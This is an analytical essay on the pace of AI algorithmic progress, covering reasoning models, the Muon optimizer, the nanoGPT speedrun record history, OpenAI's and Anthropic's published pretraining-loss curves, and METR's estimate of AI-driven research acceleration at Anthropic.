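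This cost of using the idea has fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that much recent benchmark progress required models that cost more to run, but that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a twelvefold increase in the cost of an answer disappears in 13 to 19 months. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling even faster, by 13-fold a year.

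### Did reasoning models speed up AI progress?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterward, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

METR's time horizon supports the same conclusion. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system can complete half of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that growth sped up by 40% from October 2024.

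Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several possible trends fit four measures. Three of them, the capability index, the time horizon and a combined mathematics score, had accelerated. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit these three best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. The trend didn't change on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which tests whether models can write working machine-learning code in five attempts without outside tools. One reason may be that companies didn't train their models for such restricted conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be easy to miss.

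Reasoning models could have caused the acceleration even though it seems to have started before o1 came out in September 2024. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the turning point in its index runs from March 2023 to August 2024, but its method could have made that date too early. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that had to meet, and if scores jump suddenly, such lines meet before the jump. With these slopes, a three-point jump in mid-September would make the lines meet in mid-April. A jump of that size is plausible, because the best score rose by ten points between late May and mid-December 2024, while the old trend would have added fewer than five.

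Even if the timing matched perfectly, this would only be a correlation. Over the same few months, companies started using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, and Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes. Research budgets were growing too. The three measures that accelerated also focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and where companies were trying hardest to improve. Automated research is a less likely cause, because the speed-up at Anthropic, which Globaia says METR assessed in November 2026, came much later.

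The size of the acceleration is also less certain than the two slopes suggest. The best-score trend in the index is based on only 17 models, and the speed-up could be from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. A point on the index has no natural meaning, so combining the benchmarks differently could change the apparent rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announces a new statistical method for the index from November 2026, after both studies.

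Some of the faster progress must have come from spending on the idea after its discovery. OpenAI said it used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's, and o3 came four months after o1. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* warned that growth like this could reach the limits of total training compute within about a year and would then slow to about fourfold a year. A method that starts with a very small budget can improve quickly for a while through more spending, even if nobody has another good idea.

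### Could someone have found it in 2022?

Most of the necessary techniques already existed. Chain-of-thought prompting and voting appeared in 2022, as did STaR, which trains a model on its own chains of thought when they lead to correct answers. Reinforcement learning was already a standard way to train chatbots on human preferences. R1-Zero's main change was to reward correct final answers and let the model write at length, which was simpler than much of what other researchers were trying.

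On the day OpenAI announced o1, van Doorn, Topaz and Rute (2024) discussed it in a forum for automated theorem proving, in *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*. Rute thought it closely resembled methods that already worked in their field, where programs search for proofs and learn from the successful ones. *DeepSeek-R1* says few studies had used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of language models. That fits Yudkowsky's picture of a rich field that invests very little in a particular idea.

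DeepSeek also applied its method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model chosen because it was released in August 2024, a month before o1, and so couldn't have learned from o1's reasoning. The trained version solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the model's ordinary assistant version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. On the 2025 exam, the trained version scored 18.1% and the assistant version 4.6%. If the cost of training depends mainly on how many parameters the model uses for each token, this experiment cost no more than about $40,000, which a university group could have paid.

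The strongest evidence that the discovery wasn't cheap comes from DeepSeek's failures with smaller models. It first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their answers got longer but became repetitive, and their AIME scores didn't meaningfully improve. DeepSeek saw large gains only when it moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters.

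The successful 7-billion-parameter model shows that size wasn't the only obstacle. It was specialised in mathematics, so it probably had more useful knowledge for reinforcement learning to build on. DeepSeek-V3-Base was also pretrained on a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek thinks this let it produce plausible solutions, so that reinforcement learning could select the best ones. A model trained on the web pages of 2021 would have had less mathematics and code to learn from.

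Weaker models also produce fewer correct answers for reinforcement learning to reward. But researchers could have started them on easier questions, so this can't fully explain why the method needed a good base model. DeepSeek's small models seem to have had a different problem, since they couldn't make use of long reasoning even when they produced it.

Short context windows were another limit in 2022. GPT-3 could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, including the question, which is less than a quarter of what R1 writes for an average competition problem. GPT-3 could have learned to reason in short chains, but it could not have achieved the most impressive results.

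These obstacles were much smaller by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about six times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3 later did. One version of GPT-4 could handle about 32,000 tokens. DeepSeek used its compute more efficiently and may have had better mathematical data, so GPT-4 wasn't necessarily the better starting point. But if GPT-4 was good enough, the field overlooked the idea for at most eighteen months, not two years or more. Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI had finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would shorten that period further.

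A delay of about a year seems more likely than either extreme. Even that would be a problem for the efficient-market argument, because the reward was so large. If Epoch AI's tenfold estimate also holds for DeepSeek, matching R1 through pretraining alone would have cost about $48 million more, or nearly 30 times the $1.6 million estimated above for R1's chips and salaries. Christiano said a tenfold return on a hand-picked success wouldn't surprise him, and this return is about three times that. If the idea instead became workable only in 2024, researchers found it almost immediately, and it is a good example of better models making new cheap discoveries possible.

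Rivals needed very little time to copy the idea once they knew it worked. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. If that is true, Anthropic already had suitable base models and the necessary tools, but didn't know or wasn't confident that the approach was worth pursuing.

A more direct test would be to apply R1-Zero's method to an old open model. Meta released LLaMA-65B in February 2023 and Llama 2 70B that July, before any reasoning model could have influenced their training data. Applying the method to Llama 2 70B would cost roughly $400,000, since it uses about twice as many parameters per token as DeepSeek's model. Researchers would first have to extend the length of text it can handle. A large improvement would show that the idea was workable more than a year before o1. A failure would be less conclusive, because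 GPT-4 was much stronger than either Meta model.

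## Do new training optimizers show that cheap gains remain?

Muon is an optimizer that Keller Jordan and several collaborators introduced in October 2024. Its history is almost entirely public, whereas OpenAI has never said what it cost to discover reasoning models. Muon cost very little to find, and developers have since used it to train models with up to a trillion parameters. How much compute it saves at that size is much less certain.

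### What an optimizer does

At each training step, a program calculates the gradient, which gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. The simplest optimizer multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. This works badly when some weights have gradients thousands of times larger than others, because no single learning rate suits them all.

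AdamW, the standard optimizer until recently, solves this by keeping two running averages for every weight: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, give its rule as:

new weight = w − η × m / (√v + ε) − η × λ × w

Here η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The last term, called weight decay, shrinks every weight a little at each step.

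If a weight's gradient is always 0.01, then m and √v are both 0.01, and the weight moves by the full learning rate. A weight whose gradient is always 10 moves as far. If the gradient keeps switching between 0.01 and −0.01, m stays near zero and the weight hardly moves, which is sensible because the gradients point in opposite directions.

### How Muon works

AdamW treats each weight separately, but most of a Transformer's weights belong to matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. An update to a matrix is a sum of changes in independent directions, and usually a few of these changes are much stronger than the rest. Muon makes their strengths, called singular values, about equal, so the update becomes nearly orthogonal. One plausible explanation for Muon's success is that the weak directions contain useful information that AdamW learns too slowly.

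Muon has four steps:

1. Add the new gradient to a running average, called the momentum matrix.
2. Divide this matrix by its overall size, so that no singular value is above 1.
3. Replace the result, X, with 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X, and do this five times.
4. Multiply by the learning rate and subtract from the weights.

The third step is a Newton–Schulz iteration. Each round changes every singular value s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵ and leaves the directions unchanged. The table shows how three singular values change over the five rounds.

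| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.11 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.70 |

The largest of the three values starts at 90 times the smallest, and all three finish within 5% of each other, though they never settle at exactly 1. Jordan (2024) explains in *Modded-NanoGPT* that his group chose coefficients that raise small values as fast as possible and leave every value between about 0.7 and 1.1, because greater precision made little difference.

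Calculating the singular values exactly would be too slow to be useful. The iteration needs only matrix multiplications, which AI chips do very quickly, so it adds less than 3% to training time, according to *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Muon also needs less memory than AdamW, since it keeps one running average instead of two. AdamW still trains the input and output layers and the weights that aren't in matrices.

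### What Muon cost to find

Muon comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text as fast as possible, using eight H100 chips. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2. The baseline, a May 2024 run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and his collaborators, took 45 minutes. Jordan reduced this to 31.4 minutes in June with a better learning rate and rotary encoding. In October, Muon cut the time by another 21%, to 24.9 minutes.

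A 31.4-minute run on eight chips costs about $8 at $2 per chip-hour, so even a thousand test runs would have cost about $8,000. The contest credits the Muon record to two people. If both had worked on it full-time for the four months since the previous record, at $1 million a year each, their time would have cost about $670,000. It probably cost far less, so Muon is well under the $1 million limit for a cheap discovery.

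Researchers had been trying orthogonal updates since at least 2015. One group tried them in 2022 and got worse results than a well-tuned ordinary optimizer gave. Muon differs from these attempts in fairly small ways. It averages the gradients before making them orthogonal, and it uses the fast iteration, which Jordan's group took from a 2024 draft by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse. Little of this depended on better models, so someone could probably have found Muon a few years earlier. That fits Yudkowsky's view that a rich field can leave good ideas almost unexplored.

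### Does the gain survive in large models?

Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory that makes the Kimi models, tested Muon at scale in early 2025. It had to add AdamW's weight decay to Muon and adjust the size of the update for each matrix, according to *MuonAll* (2025).

The second change corrects for updates that shrink as matrices grow. If every singular value is 1, the typical entry in an update with A rows and B columns is 1/√max(A, B). That is 0.031 for a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and 0.0078 for a 4,096 by 16,384 matrix, so the weights in the larger one would move only a quarter as far. Moonshot multiplies the learning rate by 0.2√max(A, B), which makes the typical entry 0.2 in both cases, about the same as with AdamW. According to the documentation of PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks, developers can then reuse the settings they had tuned for AdamW.

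Moonshot trained a model called Moonlight this way, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonlight has 16 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, so training took about 10²³ FLOP. That much compute costs roughly $220,000 at recent prices, so even the first demonstration at scale was fairly cheap.

Other developers soon adopted Muon. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) list as examples Kimi K2 (1 trillion parameters), GLM-4.5 (355 billion) and Arcee Trinity (400 billion). PyTorch now includes Muon among its standard optimizers.

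Moonshot claimed that Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW. Such claims are common, and Wen and colleagues found good reason to doubt them. Eight of the ten recent optimizers they listed came with a claimed twofold speedup. But when they changed only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe from GPT-3, AdamW became up to twice as fast on a small model. A new optimizer could therefore be twice as fast as that recipe but no faster than AdamW with a better learning rate.

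To make the comparison fairer, they tuned each of eleven optimizers separately, adjusting one setting at a time until no change improved the result. They trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and measured how much more data AdamW needed than the other optimizers to reach the same loss. The best gains were about 1.4-fold for the smallest models and 1.3-fold for mid-sized ones. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's gain was only 1.1-fold, and its average benchmark score was slightly lower than AdamW's (66.98% vs. 67.15%). A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

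This would make Muon the opposite of the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. However, the prediction is for a model almost six times larger than any the researchers trained, with little training text for its size. They found that gains from Muon and similar optimizers increase with more text, and developers now train on far more than the Chinchilla rule recommends. With a lot of text, though, two rivals, SOAP and Kron, overtook Muon.

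Muon has done better in larger tests. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared it with AdamW on models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, using about 5 × 10²² FLOP, more than 30 times as much as the biggest runs by Wen and colleagues. Muon matched or beat AdamW on both models. Its advantage was clearest with large batches, where the model processes more text before each update. Muon kept improving as batches grew, while AdamW didn't. Large batches let more chips work at once, so training finishes sooner.

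Batch size may also explain why optimizer studies disagree so much. Another group found that two variants of AdamW beat Muon. But its most careful experiments used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. A company with thousands of chips will want very large batches, and Muon does best with those.

Muon was therefore easily cheap enough to count, but it may not meet the threshold for impact, which is a 1.5-fold gain at the scale of leading models. A gain of 1.1- to 1.3-fold seems more likely. Even a 1.1-fold gain would save about $45 million for a company that would otherwise spend $500 million on final training runs, which is about 70 times the generous estimate of what Muon cost to find. Savings of that size are reason enough for a developer to adopt an optimizer, so wide adoption doesn't show that the gain is large.

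### Newer optimizers

By September 2026, developers were increasingly using Muon for pretraining, according to *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026). Most of the newer optimizers modify Muon. NorMuon evens out the sizes of the update's rows after the Newton–Schulz step, which can leave some rows much larger than others. MuonEq does something similar before that step. *MUON+* (2026) adds one normalization step and reports better results than plain Muon at every size it tested. *Monarch-Muon* (October 2026) aims to make Muon faster and reduce its memory use.

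*Dion* (2025) addresses the computation that Muon adds to very large training runs. In theory, Muon would add only about 0.5% for a model like Meta's Llama 3 405B. The overhead is higher in practice because developers divide such a model among thousands of chips, and many of those chips repeat the same calculation.

The gains from these follow-ups look small so far. NorMuon cut the speedrun record by about 0.6%, and Polar Express, a more accurate replacement for the Newton–Schulz step, cut it by 0.3%. These figures may understate the methods' value, since each method had to improve on a recipe that people had already tuned around plain Muon.

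A newer track of the speedrun tests optimizers more directly, because contestants may change only the optimizer and a few related settings. They compete to reach the target in the fewest training steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) mentions an early goal of 3,500 steps. By May 2026, people had got down to 2,990, about 15% fewer, and AI agents had reached 2,930. Most entries started from Muon, so this is progress beyond Muon, but the improvement was smaller than Muon's own and took contributions from many people.

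### Is the speedrun running out of ideas?

The main speedrun gives an unusually complete record of the improvements people can still find on a fixed problem. The table combines times from *Modded-NanoGPT* and METR (2026), with the June 2026 time from Wang (2026). Jordan changed the timing rules in early 2025, so the second row starts from the January record as he later re-timed it.

| Period | Record time | Average cut per month | Records | Average cut per record |
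|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 – January 2025 | 45 → 2.93 minutes | 29% | 20 | 13% |
| February – August 2025 | 3.01 → 2.81 minutes | 1% | 7 | 1.0% |
| September 2025 – March 2026 | 2.81 → 1.43 minutes | about 9% | 49 | 1.4% |
| April – early June 2026 | 1.43 → 1.33 minutes | about 3% | – | – |

Nobody set a record for nearly four months in early 2025. The small gains that followed are slightly doubtful, because four of the records probably missed the target loss by about 0.001. Jordan kept them as records because he thought one of his own changes had caused the error.

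A commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* wrote that people had assumed the contest was saturated by then. Most of that autumn's improvements came from the person who wrote the post, who didn't work in AI and had been experimenting with language models in their spare time for only six months.

The post lists 16 changes that each saved between half a second and four seconds, by the author's rough estimates. One change let each token mix in a little of the previous token, because the model was wasting part of its attention looking back one position. The author found some of the ideas by studying the model's predictions instead of reading papers, reasoning that everyone else had read the same papers. For example, the model could perfectly predict an odd web address the second time it appeared, and working out how led to a better way of setting how far back the model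 looks.

The recovery came mainly from more frequent records, with seven times as many as in the months before. The average cut per record rose only from 1.0% to 1.4%. If people had been running out of ideas in early 2025, we would expect the later records to be smaller, or at least rarer. It seems more likely that too few people were trying. Unannounced help from AI might also have contributed to the faster pace, as METR suggests.

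Larger gains still turn up occasionally. In January, ClassicLarry (*New Record*, 2026) saved 5.6 seconds, mostly by adding a table that gives the model extra information about each pair of neighbouring tokens. This cut the number of training steps by 9% and the total time by roughly 4% to 6%, several times the average saving for that period.

The huge early gains are less informative than they look, because contestants were mostly catching up with published research. METR sorted the records by the source of their ideas. Ideas taken directly from other work gave a 6.7-fold speedup, those adapted from other work gave threefold, and those invented for the speedrun gave 1.6-fold. The sorting is rough, since a record can combine several changes, but it explains much of the slowdown after January 2025, when contestants had used up most of the known improvements and had to invent more of their own.

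Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, and it gave a 1.26-fold speedup. About 19 of the later records, a third of them, were inventions, and together they account for the remaining 1.27-fold speedup, roughly the same as Muon's. On this evidence, inventions have become more frequent, but each one gives a much smaller speedup.

### Are the later gains more expensive?

Small gains are harder to confirm because two identical runs end with slightly different losses. Averaging several runs reduces this random variation, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of runs, so confirming a gain one-tenth as large takes about 100 times as many runs. The cost of each run has fallen about 30-fold since May 2024, from $12 to about 40 cents, so the compute cost of a convincing test has risen roughly threefold and remains tiny.

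Labour has probably risen more. In spring 2026, three Yale students tried a couple of dozen changes, including several new optimizers (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*). About a third failed on the first run, and most of the others made training slower or the model worse. One change succeeded, cutting the record from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds. It removes the part of each token's attention output that repeats what the token already contains, and 36 adjustable numbers control how much is removed.

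If each student spent a month on the project, the 0.7% gain took three months of work in total. Even if Muon's two credited inventors each spent four months on it, Muon gave about 12 times as much improvement per month of work. These times are guesses, and comparing a famous success with a class project is a bit unfair. But the difference is large enough that errors in the guesses probably wouldn't reverse it.

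The failures fit the earlier distinction between drawing records and picking from a pool. As djdumpling points out, a replacement has to beat something skilled people have tuned for months, while an addition only has to be better than nothing.

None of the recent records comes close to being high-impact by itself. A 1.5-fold gain would take about 30 records of the recent average size. But the 36 records from late October 2025 to March 2026 together produced a 1.64-fold gain, so a steady supply of very small ideas can have the same effect as one important discovery if enough people keep looking.

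### What can a small contest show about leading models?

By early 2025, a record-setting run used about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, while GPT-4 used roughly 40 million times as much. An idea that helps at the small scale could easily fail at GPT-4's scale. Jordan expects some speedrun tricks to fail this way, such as capping how confident the model's predictions can get.

The gains shrink somewhat with modest increases in model size, but they don't disappear. In January 2025, Jordan applied the speedrun's methods to a model with about 350 million parameters and cut its training time from 5.8 hours to 29 minutes. This was a 12-fold speedup, compared with 15-fold for the smaller model at the time. In an earlier test, the October 2024 recipe cut costs 2.5-fold for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, after making the small model more than three times as fast to train.

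Hans Gundlach reaches a similar conclusion in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. He finds that gains in the speedrun are slightly larger for smaller models, and that none of its ideas clearly becomes more valuable with scale, as the Transformer did. He estimates that efficiency at the speedrun's model size has improved about 1.6-fold a year since 2019. He also estimates that almost all of the speedrun's improvement came from using fewer operations, while running them faster contributed only about 1.1-fold.

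Some of the ideas have already spread beyond the contest. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy said that many of the recent improvements to his model nanochat came from the speedrun. Companies may be using other ideas from it without saying so, or may have found them years ago. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* says that leading laboratories are probably well ahead. If so, some of the contest's inventions are rediscoveries, and they are better evidence of what outsiders can find than of what remains for the best-informed researchers to find.

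The contest can also miss good ideas. Contestants can't change the training data, which was the biggest source of improvement in Patel and Han's experiments. A better way of dividing text into tokens produced a 2.77-minute run in January 2025, faster than the official record, but it didn't count because the rules keep the tokens fixed. Contestants also couldn't find a correction like Chinchilla's with only one size of model.

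Short runs put new optimizers at a particular disadvantage. djdumpling thinks four of them failed because they rely on averages that take more than 1,500 steps to become useful. One of the four, AdEMAMix, averages gradients over tens of thousands of steps, while the students' record run lasted only 1,450 steps.

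## Has progress kept pace with spending since 2023?

The speedrun is a small contest, so it can't show whether ideas are getting scarcer at the companies that build leading models. Outsiders rarely learn which ideas those companies use, but they can compare how fast the models improve with how much the companies spend. Progress seems to have sped up since 2023, but spending has grown much faster.

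### Faster progress can come with poorer returns

Progress per dollar can fall even as progress speeds up, and the same is true of discoveries per dollar. If a company's models gain 10 points on a capability index from $1 billion of research one year and 20 points from $3 billion the next, progress has doubled but progress per dollar has fallen by a third.

Progress can also stay steady while returns fall. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that before AI began to help much with the research, each improvement took more work than the last, but growth in staff and compute made up for it.

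Larger training runs can also cause an acceleration, so it is weak evidence about ideas unless we know how quickly those runs grew.

### Catching up is faster than leading

The highest estimates of efficiency gains come from models that match the capabilities of earlier ones. Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher, estimated that the compute needed to match an earlier model fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. If new ideas were the only cause, the field would have needed seven to ten discoveries every year, each cutting the compute needed by a factor of 1.5.

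The main objection is that the earlier models may have been inefficient. Suppose a later model matches an earlier one with 900 times less compute after two years, which looks like a 30-fold gain each year. If the earlier model used five times more compute than the best methods of its day required, later progress accounts for only a 180-fold gain, or about 13-fold a year. A fivefold excess is plausible, since Mertens and colleagues found that some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same score.

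Catching up is also easier than leading, because followers know which methods work and can use distillation. If the leading companies had improved their own methods 16- to 60-fold a year while increasing their compute fivefold, the combined gain would have been 80- to 300-fold a year. GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, so each year would have brought a bigger jump than the one between those two models. Progress from 2023 to 2025 was fast, but probably not that fast. The catch-up estimate is better evidence of how quickly known ideas spread than of how often anyone finds a new one.

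### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders an unusually direct view of a leading company's pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers use pretraining loss as a shared safety measure. He also published OpenAI's own record on this measure, although it shows competitors more clearly where the company stands.

The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI's own software. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave each correct next token. A loss of 0.91 therefore means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−0.91), or about 40%. The losses below come from *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026).

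| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. An improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the earlier rate and about six months at the later one. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines, and METR has since given a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till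 glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The earlier fitted line makes progress look more gradual than it was. GPT-4 came months after GPT-3.5 and lowered the loss by 0.08, slightly more than the line falls in its first three years. After GPT-4, the loss mostly stayed flat. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, scored about the same, and that GPT-4.5 was the main exception in between.

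OpenAI may have found better pretraining methods even though the loss stayed flat, because a company can use a better method either to lower the loss or to reach the same loss with less compute. If OpenAI had cut the compute needed to reach GPT-4's loss threefold every year and kept the loss the same, its efficiency would have improved 27-fold in three years, but the chart would still show a flat loss. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show whether efficiency had improved.

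### Why did the loss start falling faster?

Larger training runs alone might explain the fall in loss on OpenAI's code from 0.91 to 0.76. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the gap between a modern Transformer's loss and the lowest possible loss shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.093. Nobody has published the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code. If it is 0.3, the fall would take about 21 times as much compute, and if it is 0.5, about 134 times. Compute that grows fivefold a year increases 125-fold in three years, which is more than enough in the first case and slightly too little in the second.

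They explain the timing less well. If the lowest possible loss is 0.5, reducing loss from 0.91 to 0.86 takes four times the compute, while reducing it from 0.81 to 0.76 takes 6.6 times. If training runs had grown steadily, the decline in loss should have slowed. A sudden acceleration requires much faster growth in compute, better methods or the end of a delay.

The forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) for a delay, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together. On gw's account, OpenAI could then apply the improvements it had accumulated in the meantime and use its larger computing capacity. The largest training runs usually take three or four months, by outside estimates, and gw counts five or six months between Spud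 and GPT-6.2, which left time for another scale-up. gw isn't certain this is what happened, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it.

A delay makes an ordinary rate of progress look like a standstill followed by a burst. If OpenAI went from 0.91 to 0.76 between March 2023 and the autumn of 2026, the average fall was about 0.04 a year, which is twice the slope of METR's first line but less than a third of the second. If there was a delay, the ideas behind the burst would date mostly from 2024 and 2025, when pretraining seemed from the chart to have stalled. That would be good evidence that researchers hadn't run out of ideas, though not that they began finding more in 2026.

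New methods may still have contributed more than gw suggests. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from gains in compute efficiency, more than from growth in compute itself. OpenAI hasn't published the compute or the methods behind each model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the progress came from compute and how much from methods.

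The way loss is measured could also explain some of the pattern. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose the old system splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and the new one splits it into 950. A model with a loss of 0.91 per token under the old system would have a loss of about 0.96 under the new one, even if it predicted the whole passage equally well. This could have hidden real progress in 2024, but it wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

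The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that the test set is small. The test also consists only of code, so a company that adds more code to its training data will get a lower loss on it, even if its models don't improve as much at anything else.

The delay, together with larger runs, seems the best explanation for why the break is so sharp.

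### Anthropic's curve and the missing half

On December 4, Anthropic replied with its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), written by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. Anthropic's smoother curve supports the idea that much of OpenAI's break came from its own delay, because we would expect a similar break at both companies if a new discovery had spread through the whole industry in early 2026.

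As Kaplan stresses, loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, because developers measure loss before that stage begins. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on that index had been rising by about 8 points a year before April 2024. At that pace, the 22-point gain, which doesn't appear in the loss record, would have taken more than two and a half years.

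In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that time. A METR research note from December 5, which Techkoll summarises, offers a hypothesis to explain this. Models also differ in how well they turn a longer answer into a better one, and that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. If OpenAI's models improved mostly in this skill before 2026 and mostly in pretraining afterwards, the overall pace could have stayed about the same.

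Taken alone, the loss record suggests that OpenAI found almost nothing new for three years and then a great deal, whereas the capability scores suggest a speed-up in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, and steady progress since. The most productive area for finding improvements probably moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning and then partly back. Anyone who counts discoveries in only one of these areas will mistake a shift to the other for a lack of discoveries.

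### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

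In the main published measurement, METR used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The table lists the main alternatives.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
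| METR, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a one-off jump before the steeper trend | 1.63 |

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were near 1.3 or 3.

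It also matters whether progress became steadily faster or jumped once, because a jump could come from a single idea or an unusually large model, while a steeper trend needs improvements to keep arriving at a faster rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Anthropic's public models could fit a single jump with Mythos, its largest family of models, and no change in the trend. The unreleased models that METR included don't fit that pattern. But the forum user dprkay, in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep matched the points quite well.

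*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers can't check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is reasonable, and it suggests that Anthropic has methods its rivals lack, but outsiders can't tell from the report how many it has or what they cost.

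### How much help would AI have to give?

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues that if AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two.

The first step is to separate the contribution of better methods from that of larger training runs. Suppose each contributed half of the old pace. If the total pace doubles while training runs keep growing as before, the contribution from methods has to rise from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old total pace, a threefold increase. If methods originally contributed two-thirds, they have to speed up 2.5-fold. Cotra settles on a range of two- to threefold to allow for uncertainty.

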